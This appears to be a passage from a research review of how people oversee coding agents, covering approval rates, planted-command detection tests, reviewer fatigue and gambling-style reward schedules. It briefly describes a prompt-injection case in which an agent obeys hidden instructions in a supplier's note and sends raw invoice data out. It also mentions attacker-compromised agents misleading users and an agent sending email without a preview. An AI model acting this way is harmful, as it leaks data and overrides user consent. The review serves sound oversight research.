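The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% within eight months. Yet users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, and they did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code as in others. This is better evidence that users stayed involved than the interruption rate alone. However, objecting after the agent's turn can get bad code fixed but comes too late to stop a harmful command.

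Although users objected at a steady rate, automated checks found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote almost all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, and developers who publish their sessions may be unusually careful or unusually enthusiastic.

Studies of usage logs differ on how often agents stop on their own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. An agent that asks at the right moment needs less supervision, but anyone who relies on an agent to ask should test whether it does.

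Heavy users of Codex, like those of Claude Code, have increased their use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that daily running time at the 99th percentile of Codex use rose by about 25% among users in organizations and about 50% among individuals, while typical use remained sporadic. In Jellyfish Research's data, the longest Claude Code turns stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes when users first adopted Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90. A new model can therefore lengthen turns temporarily, though Anthropic saw no such jumps in its earlier data.

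### What smaller studies add

Logs show what people did but rarely why. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. Nine of the 13 were working within their own expertise and carefully reviewed every change. Another three, on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and whether the program worked. Two of them refused software packages that the agent tried to install.

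This is good evidence that skilled people can keep control when they choose to. It can't show whether they do so over time, because each observation lasted 45 minutes, and people may check more carefully while a researcher is watching. The survey relied on volunteers from AI-related projects, and only 6% of those invited responded.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

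In the same survey, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, while 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Since these total more than 100%, at least 9% of respondents reported both. Many said they adjusted their oversight to the situation, with 76.6% looking more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 70.1% paying more attention when the work was important or risky. Such adjustment is much of good delegation, and a single average for each person would hide it.

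Self-reports like these are weak evidence. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from fatigue or a deadline. An agent that learned from such approvals to stop asking could treat a choice the user made while tired as permanent permission.

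Only one of these smaller studies, *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), followed the same people for more than one session, and it covered two days. It asked 10 people to use an agent, which learned from their edits, to schedule a series of talks. Their reported reliance on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.02). Their comfort with letting it write emails rose to nearly 6.8. Their comfort with letting it write and send emails without confirmation rose only from about 3 to 4.3, and barely changed for emails asking someone to clarify a point.

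The agent also got better at the task because it reused each person's rules and wording, so the improvement may have fully justified the greater reliance. The emails went to simulated speakers, so no participant had to deal with a real professor after a bad message. The study also had no comparison group using an agent that didn't learn.

People can also hand over more than they mean to in their first session. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can use files, email and other programs. One task was to have the agent write and send an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students raised this as a concern.

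The students' ratings show that they could think the agent did a task fairly well and still wish it had asked first. On a five-point scale, their wish to be asked averaged 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. They also trusted the agent less on the email task, at 3.10 compared with 3.80 to 3.95 elsewhere, although they rated the task a moderate success at 3.70. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that users regret that the agent acted without checking with them, even if it did a decent job. One student had explicitly told the agent to send the message and still expected a chance to review it.

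Students were much less concerned about approval when checking which version of an assignment to submit, even though the stakes were higher, because they could verify the answer before acting on it. This suggests that they objected to losing the final decision on something irreversible that another person would see. But the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

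Surveys of what people would like to delegate can miss this reaction. In Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues' *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 US adults rated imagined tasks from nine areas of life, and communication was among the areas they were most willing to automate. Many also wanted to keep oversight or the final say. Someone may agree to "automate my email" and realize what limit they should have set only after a message has gone out.

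### Why a rising trend can mislead

The rise from 20% to over 40% in Anthropic's study may reflect people changing their habits, but it could also arise because cautious users were more likely to stop using the agent. Suppose that out of 100 new users, 20 always use auto-approve and 80 never do. If 16 of the first group and 24 of the second are still using the agent months later, the share on auto-approve has doubled to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

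The study covered people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it about five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These people probably differed from the typical newcomer from the start, in their jobs, equipment and attitude to risk. The results may therefore reflect a change in who remains rather than a change in habits. Researchers would have to follow the same users from their first session onwards to separate the two.

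New users distort averages in the opposite direction. If experienced users auto-approve 40% of their sessions and an equal number of newcomers auto-approve 20%, the average drops to 30% (assuming equal use), even though nobody has become more careful. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic says this may be one reason the longest turns got shorter. It also suspects that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

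A change in the mix of tasks can matter more than a change in permission settings. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and running live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. If users had auto-approved the same share of each kind of work throughout, the overall rate would have looked flat even as agents took more unchecked actions where mistakes do more damage.

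Growth in delegation is also hard to interpret because the amount of autonomy that is warranted changes as agents improve. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the code may have improved.

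To tell them apart, the study compared how approval changed for each agent among 108 reviewers who had worked with at least two. If one agent's code had improved, approvals should have risen more for that agent than for the others. This is a sensible test for improvement in a single product, but it can't rule out that all the agents improved together, as they did over this period. A stronger test would be to give reviewers work with known errors at the start and again months later.

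A product change can make earlier and later measurements of delegation incomparable. When Anthropic made automated review the default for many new sessions in August 2026, the share of sessions without routine permission prompts could rise without any user deciding to delegate more. An unchanged settings file also had a different effect, because auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. A user with a blanket rule allowing Python could therefore have given the agent less freedom in September than in June. Comparisons across that date need to separate users' choices from changes in the product.

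Even a real increase in delegation would not by itself show that users delegate too much. Auto-approving routine edits in a sandbox raises average delegation just as much as giving an agent unchecked access to customer records.

Anthropic came closest to distinguishing these cases. It had Claude score its sample of customers' tool calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Most groups scored low for risk, and few scored high for both risk and autonomy. Deploying fixes to live web applications, for example, scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. But Claude could not always tell real actions from tests, and an average can hide a few reckless deployments among many careful ones. The scores also cover a single period, so they can't show whether risky actions without approval are becoming more common. A company could find out by repeating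 the exercise every few months for the same customers and reporting the riskiest actions separately.

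## Testing whether approvals catch harmful actions

In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval.

Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but acknowledged that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, careful review would also produce a very high approval rate. Suppose one request in 2,000 is harmful, as in the worked example. A reviewer who refused only the harmful one would approve 99.95%. Actual users refuse 3%, or 60 in 2,000, so they must refuse at least 59 for some other reason, such as a command being slow or irrelevant to the task. The harmful request could be among the 60 refused or the 1,940 approved, and the approval rate would be 97% either way.

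Users' responses to plans are a poor measure of whether they notice danger. A user may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they want, and sending it back takes little effort because the work has not started. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them, but they might still overlook a dangerous step.

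To find out whether approvals catch harmful actions, someone has to slip in a request known to be harmful and count how many people refuse it.

### The planted-command study

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the agent's real request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

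Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, whereas automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

Researchers described similar declines long before coding agents existed. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching a display for rare signals get worse at it over time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites later work on computer security. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people readily accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate, and Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few users noticed or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. In 2015 Anderson and colleagues found, using brain scans, that people's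 response to repeated warnings faded less when the warnings changed in appearance. Akhawe and Felt had also found in 2013 that a warning's design matters.

With 1,053 people, the 13.6% figure has a sampling error of only about two percentage points either way. The way Anthropic set up the test raises more serious doubts.

Anthropic published the result in the same article that announced automated review as the default, and a low score for human reviewers supported that decision. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long written about agent security, wrote the next day that "confirmation fatigue is real" and accepted automated review as the better option. He asked for more independent confirmation of a different claim in the article, that Claude Code now resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

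The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where no command could damage their own projects. Someone who knows that might approve a deletion they would refuse at work, which would make the measured rate too low. Other features of the study probably made it too high. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the danger was visible in the text of the command, which is often not the case in real sessions. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

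It is hard to say which of these errors is larger. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that detection can be very low even for an obvious danger, but it is an unreliable estimate of detection in any particular workplace.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could mean either that about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, an employer could give the risky approvals to the people who read every prompt, but this would achieve nothing in the second. Planting two or more commands per person would have distinguished the two cases.

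The fall from 17% to 5% has the same limit because it compares different people. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly will reach the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads them, so the late group may have contained more fast clickers from the start. Approval fatigue is still a likely explanation for much of the drop, especially given the older research. Randomly assigning people to see the command early or late would make the comparison more reliable, but Anthropic did not report whether it did this.

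### Other experiments with known bad requests

Two independent experiments found much higher detection rates. Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and allowed 94% of the necessary actions.

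Refusal rates varied greatly with the action. Only 12% of the group refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. When the assistant asked to post publicly that the user was travelling, 79% refused. A single detection rate for a product would hide differences of this size. Some of the approvals were also arguably not mistakes.

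Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, six of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions, copies the raw invoice data into a file, and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so a reviewer could not tell from the approval prompt that anything was wrong.

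The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Another group also saw the exact details of the action and refused 57%. The refusal rate rose to 68% when the prompt added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and to 76% when it added a statement of what the action would amount to. The increase from 68% to 76% could easily be chance in groups of 20, but the overall rise suggests that people approve harmful requests partly because the prompt leaves out information they need, and not only because of fatigue.

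These groups saw far more bad requests than a real user would. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe and 39% of those in Yan's went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. People who have just refused two requests have good reason to read the next one. The high share of bad requests may explain only part of the gap, since the experiments also differed in their participants and tasks, but it makes 45% and 60% doubtful as estimates for ordinary work.

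Detection rates can also be very low when the agent itself misleads the user. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people used agents that an attacker had compromised, and 8.6% of the participants noticed.

People who miss a problem often feel sure they haven't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants had a coding agent write short Python programs, some of which contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned display of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. An organization therefore can't measure its detection rate by asking staff how carefully they review. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, almost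 half of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate near 13.6%.

### What these detection rates are worth

In the worked example, one action in 2,000 caused a $5,000 loss, so the expected loss without review was $2.50 per action. Each review cost 25 cents. The measured detection rates give the following results.

| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests refused | Loss prevented per action | Loss that remains |
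|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.125 | $2.375 |
| Anthropic | All testers | 13.6% | $0.34 | $2.16 |
| Anthropic | Testers early in a session | 17% | $0.425 | $2.075 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 45% | $1.125 | $1.375 |
| Yan | Non-developers approving every action | 59.6% | $1.49 | $1.01 |

The testers' overall detection rate was just above the 10% at which review pays for itself in this example, for a gain of 9 cents per action. After 50 prompts, they did no better than the tired reviewer described earlier.

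That calculation may overstate the cost of a tired reviewer's approval, because it includes ten seconds of reading. Someone who clicks "approve" at once spends perhaps one second, worth 2.5 cents, and even a 5% detection rate covers that cost. But if the prompt breaks the user's concentration, the cost is $7.50, and none of the detection rates in the table comes close to justifying it.

A review can also be worth its cost without making an action safe. In the example of the agent about to delete old branches from a server with no backup, the expected loss was $144. A reviewer with a 13.6% detection rate would prevent almost $20 of that for 25 cents, but about $124 would remain, compared with $14.40 after careful review. A company that allowed the deletion because "a human approves it" would be relying on a reviewer who would usually miss the problem.

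### Code review over several months

The best evidence on changes that take months comes from code review, where public projects record each decision. *Habituation at the Gate* examined 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from coding agents.

The approval rate mentioned earlier rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last. Over the same span, inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The researchers suggest that pull requests were waiting longer in a queue and then getting less attention. The 13.5 hours include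 the wait, so they don't measure how long anyone spent reading.

The researchers checked several other explanations:

- Reviewers might have become more lenient about everything. But approval of pull requests written by people, in the same projects, fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' work rose.
- Later pull requests might have been smaller and easier to check. Their median size barely changed.
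- Something might have changed over the calendar year that affected all reviewers alike. In a statistical model for each reviewer, approval rose with the number of reviews done and hardly at all with the date.

Like the comparison between agents described earlier, these checks can't rule out that the agents' code got better, which the researchers acknowledge. Better code from agents would raise approval of agents' work and leave approval of human work unchanged, which is the pattern they found. The size of a change is a poor indicator of its quality. The model that separates experience from the date looks more relevant, but each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, and a median of 17 reviews per person provides little information to separate their effects.

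The drop in comments is ambiguous for the same reason. A reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write, however closely they read. The researchers emphasize that people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most, but some of that link would appear even if attention had stayed constant, because reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve than one they send back. Settling the matter would require checking how often the approved code later turned out to be faulty.

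In a September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang looked for signs of fatigue in reviewers' comments. They used the same reviews, so their finding that approval rose is not independent confirmation. They measured how varied and how unpredictable the vocabulary was, how often comments referred to specific pieces of code, and whether they asked for a concrete change. None of the four measures declined with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 words. Reviewers left fewer comments, but those they left were no shorter or vaguer, which is some evidence against the idea that they had stopped reading.

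Yu and colleagues did find a change using sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain. But reviewers changed in different directions, and a project's needs also change over seven months, so the later comments weren't necessarily worse. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how specific the comments were, so a manager watching the wording for signs of fatigue would probably notice them only after decisions had been affected.

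Even in the last tenth of their experience, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' pull requests, counting both first and later reviews. People approve permission prompts at a far higher rate, and those who are strict about one may be relaxed about the other.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

In a survey published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about both reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share of developers who often skipped close review was highest for access to the internet and outside services, at 36%, and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive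 files, at 21%.

The habit of inspecting diffs, which show line by line what a change adds and removes, did seem to carry over. Developers who did this were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive data. They may simply be more careful people. Having something concrete to inspect may also help, which fits Hossain and colleagues' results.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, but a company has little reason to expect that circulating stories of deleted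 databases will improve its approvals by itself.

Developers also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from documentation to security work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. If everyone matched autonomy to the stakes in the same way, the activity should matter much more. But developers may be matching autonomy to their own circumstances, since the remaining 70.3% includes differences in how each developer treats particular activities, as well as measurement error. For the same activity, a developer with excellent tests could be right to give agents more freedom than a developer with a fragile live system.

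People who granted more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review and no more likely to use other safeguards.

These findings are all self-reported. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues did not ask which commands people had cleared in advance with allow rules. They also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed the questionnaire suspiciously fast. Even so, the results are good reason for a team with strict code review to check whether anyone is reading the permission prompts.

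### How an organization can run its own test

Logs are an easy place to start. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposed scheme for assessing agents in banks and similar firms, recommends checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject what the agent proposes. Under this scheme, an agent whose reviewers accept everything by reflex does not count as having human approval, even if its settings require it. Approvals that consistently take under a second suggest that reviewers aren't checking the proposals. Slow approvals are harder to interpret, since the user may have been away from the screen.

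The scheme would measure the detection rate by periodically inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless and intercepting them before they take effect. A workable version has six steps.

1. Write the planted requests. They should look like the agent's normal requests and be clearly wrong to anyone who reads them and knows the task. Include several types, such as a deletion outside the project, a file sent to an unknown address, and a script whose name looks routine but whose contents do damage. Yan's results suggest that the rates will differ widely between types, so record them separately. Ask a few experienced colleagues to judge the requests first, with plenty of time. If they can't spot the problem from what the prompt shows, the prompt needs fixing before anyone tests the staff.

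2. Make sure that nothing can run. It is safer to add an extra prompt than to change the text of a real one, because a user who approves altered text would also release a real command that nobody has read. The software should discard the planted request whatever the answer and return to the agent's work. Someone on the security team has to know about the test, or a vigilant employee who reports the request could set off a real emergency response.

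3. Count refusals of harmless requests as well. A user who refuses everything would score 100% on the planted ones and get no work done. Hossain and colleagues reported both rates for this reason. In their experiment, the display that caught the most unsafe requests also lowered approval of legitimate ones, from 92% to 86%.

4. Choose the number of planted requests according to the decision at stake. Suppose that review is worthwhile above a 10% detection rate. If staff refuse 14 of 100 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%, which doesn't settle the matter. With 56 refusals out of 400, the range narrows to between 11% and 18%. A small team can still get a clear answer if the result is bad. When nobody refuses any of 30 planted requests, the team can be 95% confident that its detection rate is below 10%. To test for fatigue, assign requests at random to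 early and late points in a session. A little over 100 at each point would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one from 17% to 5%. Spread the requests over many people, since ten answers from one person say less about a workforce than one answer from each of ten people. But give at least some people two or more, to find out whether a few careful reviewers are doing all the catching.

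5. Leave long gaps between planted requests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The second group was tiny, yet the result suggests that a recent scare raises attention briefly and would make the next measurement too favourable. Feedback may have a longer effect. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of that experiment and 51% in the second half, after they had seen their results, although practice may also have helped. It is therefore better to hold back individual results until the measurement is over. With 50 developers and one planted request each every two weeks, 400 requests would take 16 weeks. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would meet one planted request in about 1,000 real ones.

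6. Get the staff's consent. Tell them beforehand that some prompts over the next few months will be tests, that the tests can't damage their work, and who will see the results. They don't need to know the dates or the wording. Let people decline without giving a reason, and keep individual scores away from managers and performance reviews. If staff fear punishment, they may start to refuse harmless requests or move their work to a tool without prompts. Consent has a price, because people who expect a test will probably read more carefully, and those who decline may be the ones who read least. The measured detection rate is then likely to be higher than the everyday one, so a poor result deserves more trust than a good one.

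## Judging whether agents reward use as gambling machines do

Low detection rates show that many people approve agents' actions without really checking them, but they don't explain why. Critics who compare agents to slot machines say part of the reason is that unpredictable success keeps people prompting. Psychologists have studied the effect of unpredictable rewards since at least the 1940s, mostly in animals and gamblers.

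### The four basic schedules

In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner described how animals, mostly pigeons, behaved when only some of their responses earned food. The four basic schedules set a requirement based on either the number of responses or the time elapsed, and that requirement is either fixed or varies around an average.

| Schedule | Which response earns the reward | Typical pattern | Example with an agent |
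|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | The last of a set number | Fast, with a pause after each reward | Sending one prompt for each of ten required corrections |
| Variable ratio | The last of an unpredictable number | Fast and steady, with little pausing | Rerunning a prompt until the program works |
| Fixed interval | The first after a set time | Slow after a reward, then faster as the time approaches | Checking on a build that always takes ten minutes |
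| Variable interval | The first after an unpredictable time | Steady but slower | Checking on a job that may take five minutes or an hour |

One session can therefore involve several schedules. Someone who keeps checking a phone to see whether an agent has finished is on an interval schedule, since checking more often doesn't make the agent faster. That is more like checking for email than playing a slot machine. The difference matters because animals respond differently on ratio and interval schedules even when each response has the same chance of a reward, as *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* points out.

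Strictly speaking, a slot machine uses a random-ratio schedule, in which every play has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results. On a variable-ratio schedule, the experimenter sets the sequence of requirements in advance. The two produce similar behaviour, but the arithmetic for agents is easier with a random-ratio schedule.

### Why occasional rewards produce persistence

Psychologists use the term extinction for the decline of a behaviour that no longer brings rewards. Extinction usually takes longer if the behaviour earned a reward only some of the time. Someone who puts a coin into a vending machine and gets nothing may try once more and then walk away, but a slot machine player can lose 20 times in a row without noticing anything unusual.

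One explanation, described in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, is that when rewards are only occasional, it is harder to notice that they have stopped, because the period after looks much like the period before. *Affective–associative two-process theory* outlines a related explanation, that people and animals give up after missing a certain number of expected rewards. If a user gives up after missing three, that takes about three failed prompts with an agent that normally succeeds 95% of the time, and seven or eight with one that succeeds 40% of the time.

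Behavioural momentum theory, by contrast, ties a behaviour's persistence to the total rate of reward in a setting, including rewards that the behaviour did not produce, according to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*. On that view, a reliable agent in a pleasant working environment could be harder to stop using than an erratic one. These theories make different predictions about what happens as agents improve, so "intermittent rewards are addictive" is too simple a summary of the research.

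Agents also rarely stop succeeding altogether, so the findings on extinction apply most directly to a task that the agent cannot do. A user might waste an afternoon on such a task because earlier tasks also took several attempts.

### Near misses

In 1953 Skinner suggested that almost winning also keeps people gambling. On a slot machine where three cherries win, two cherries and a lemon look close to a win, although they don't make a win on the next spin any more likely. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed the evidence for this effect and found it much less consistent than its reputation suggests.

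In one of the most cited experiments, Kassinove and Schare had people play a simulated machine on which 15%, 30% or 45% of spins were near misses. They then removed wins and near misses and counted how many more times people played. The average was about 10 in the 30% group and six or seven in the other groups, though a few persistent players may have distorted these averages. Ghezzi and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and an older one in three experiments. Only one experiment showed an effect of near-miss frequency, and the most effective frequency was 66%.

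After Côté and colleagues stopped all wins, the group that still saw near misses played longer than the group that didn't. However, every win in the first part of the experiment had come right after a near miss, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next play, whereas near misses on real slot machines don't predict wins.

Pisklak and colleagues tested whether near misses prolong play, first with pigeons and then with students, 178 of whom played long enough to reach the part without wins. In both groups, near misses prolonged play no more than other losses did. A further experiment with pigeons suggested that this kind of test may be poor at detecting such an effect, so the negative results don't rule it out.

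Near misses seem to increase people's desire to gamble more reliably than they increase how long people play. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies and found three in which near misses lengthened sessions and three in which they made no difference to how many times people played. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022), a set of online replications, found that near misses increased the desire to continue, the speed of play and the size of the next bet. People also rated near misses as more pleasant than other losses, the reverse of the original finding. In a preregistered scratch-card study by Stange and Dixon, listed in FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of cards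 people bought.

A near miss by an agent often carries real information, so trying again can be sensible. A program that passes nine of its ten tests may well be one correction away from working, much as a basketball player who hits the rim can adjust the next shot. Near misses did predict success in Côté and colleagues' experiment, a flaw that makes it a better model of agents than of slot machines.

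The danger is that the unfinished part of a task may be the hardest. *Just one more prompt: the coding agents addiction*, a newsletter essay, describes a developer whose feature always seemed one prompt from completion. The last fifth of the feature took more prompts than the rest, and the work produced 13,758 new lines of code, too many for anyone to review properly.

### Losses disguised as wins

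Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once. A player who bets 20 cents and gets 15 back has lost five cents, but the machine plays the sounds and animations of a win. Gambling researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, had 153 regular players at an Ontario casino play two simulated machines for 250 spins each. Both machines cost 20 cents a spin and returned 92.4% of the money bet. The single-line game had 13 wins and 237 plain losses. The 20-line game had 168 plain losses and signalled a win on the other 82 spins, but only 33 of those were real wins. The other 49 were losses disguised as wins, in which the player got back less than the bet.

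A hidden sensor measured how hard people pressed the button to start the next spin, as a sign of excitement. They reacted to disguised losses much as they did to small wins, and they overwhelmingly preferred the 20-line game. Barton and colleagues found five studies in which disguised losses led players to overestimate how often they had won. This evidence is more consistent than the evidence on near misses. The machine's feedback also seems to matter. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, found that players treated disguised losses more like losses when the machine made a negative sound.

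The equivalent for a coding agent would be a result that looks finished but takes more time than it saves. Suppose an agent saves a programmer half an hour on a feature, but a hidden bug later takes two hours to find. The programmer felt successful at first but lost an hour and a half overall. A slot machine displays the player's credits immediately, while a programmer may not discover the lost time until weeks later.

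Some of these hidden drawbacks do occur. In an online experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who used agents completed their first task more accurately but understood their code substantially less well. They did not do much better when they had to extend the code, yet they preferred working with agents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers therefore took on some of the extra work, which the person who wrote the prompt might never notice.

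Neither study shows that an agent's typical success is a loss disguised as a win. Slot machines are set so that players lose on average, but nothing guarantees that people who use agents will. The comparison has to be judged case by case, by checking how each result turned out.

### Coding an agent log as a schedule

To apply this to a real product, a researcher has to define the response, the reward, and the delay between them. For the charge about compulsive prompting, the response is a prompt that asks for work, the reward is a result that seems to the user to succeed, and the delay is the time from sending the prompt to seeing that result. Suppose a short log contains these five prompts.

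| What the user asks for | Delay | What happens | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An export button | 6 minutes | Four of ten tests pass | No reward |
| A fix for the date column | 3 minutes | Nine of ten tests pass | Near miss |
| An explanation of time zones | 20 seconds | The agent explains them | Question, not counted |
| One time zone throughout | 4 minutes | All tests pass, and the code lasts | Reward |
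| A progress bar | 2 minutes | It works, but the user removes it a week later because it slows exports | Loss disguised as a win |

Two of the four requests for work seemed to succeed at the time (50%), but only one result lasted (25%). The 50% rate better explains why the user kept prompting, but the 25% rate is a better measure of whether the prompting was worthwhile.

White's *The lever and the enter key* defines reward much more broadly. White argues that because an agent responds to every prompt with visible activity, its users get nearly continuous low-grade reward, plus occasional larger wins on a variable-ratio schedule. On that definition, the rate in the example would be 100%. White acknowledges that the account is untested. A log can't show whether it is right, because it records what appeared on the screen and not what the user found rewarding.

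Counting every message to an agent as a pull of the lever would greatly exaggerate the resemblance to a gambling machine, so it matters in practice that questions are left out. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) reports on 4,782 sessions collected from software engineers. In the 33% of sessions with at least three user messages, people switched between asking about code, planning, reviewing and requesting changes. The other sessions ended after one or two messages, although one person may start many sessions in a day.

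#### A 40% success rate

Suppose each prompt has a 40% chance of success, regardless of earlier results. A success takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 prompts on average. The chance that any given five prompts all fail is 0.6^5, or 7.8%. Over 100 prompts, the user should expect about three separate runs of five or more failures. Long runs of failures would be normal with such an agent, and the user would have little reason to see them as a sign to stop.

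Real requests, though, are unlikely to be independent, because a user who learns from each failure may raise the odds on the next attempt. The logged success rate would then rise with each attempt at the same task, which does not happen with a slot machine.

The odds can also fall with each failed attempt, because each failure is evidence that the task is too hard for the agent. Suppose half of all tasks have a 75% chance of success per prompt and the other half only 5%. The overall success rate for first prompts is still 40%, but the chance that the first five prompts on a task all fail is now 39%. A user who has seen five failures almost certainly has one of the hard tasks, so the next prompt has about a 5% chance of success.

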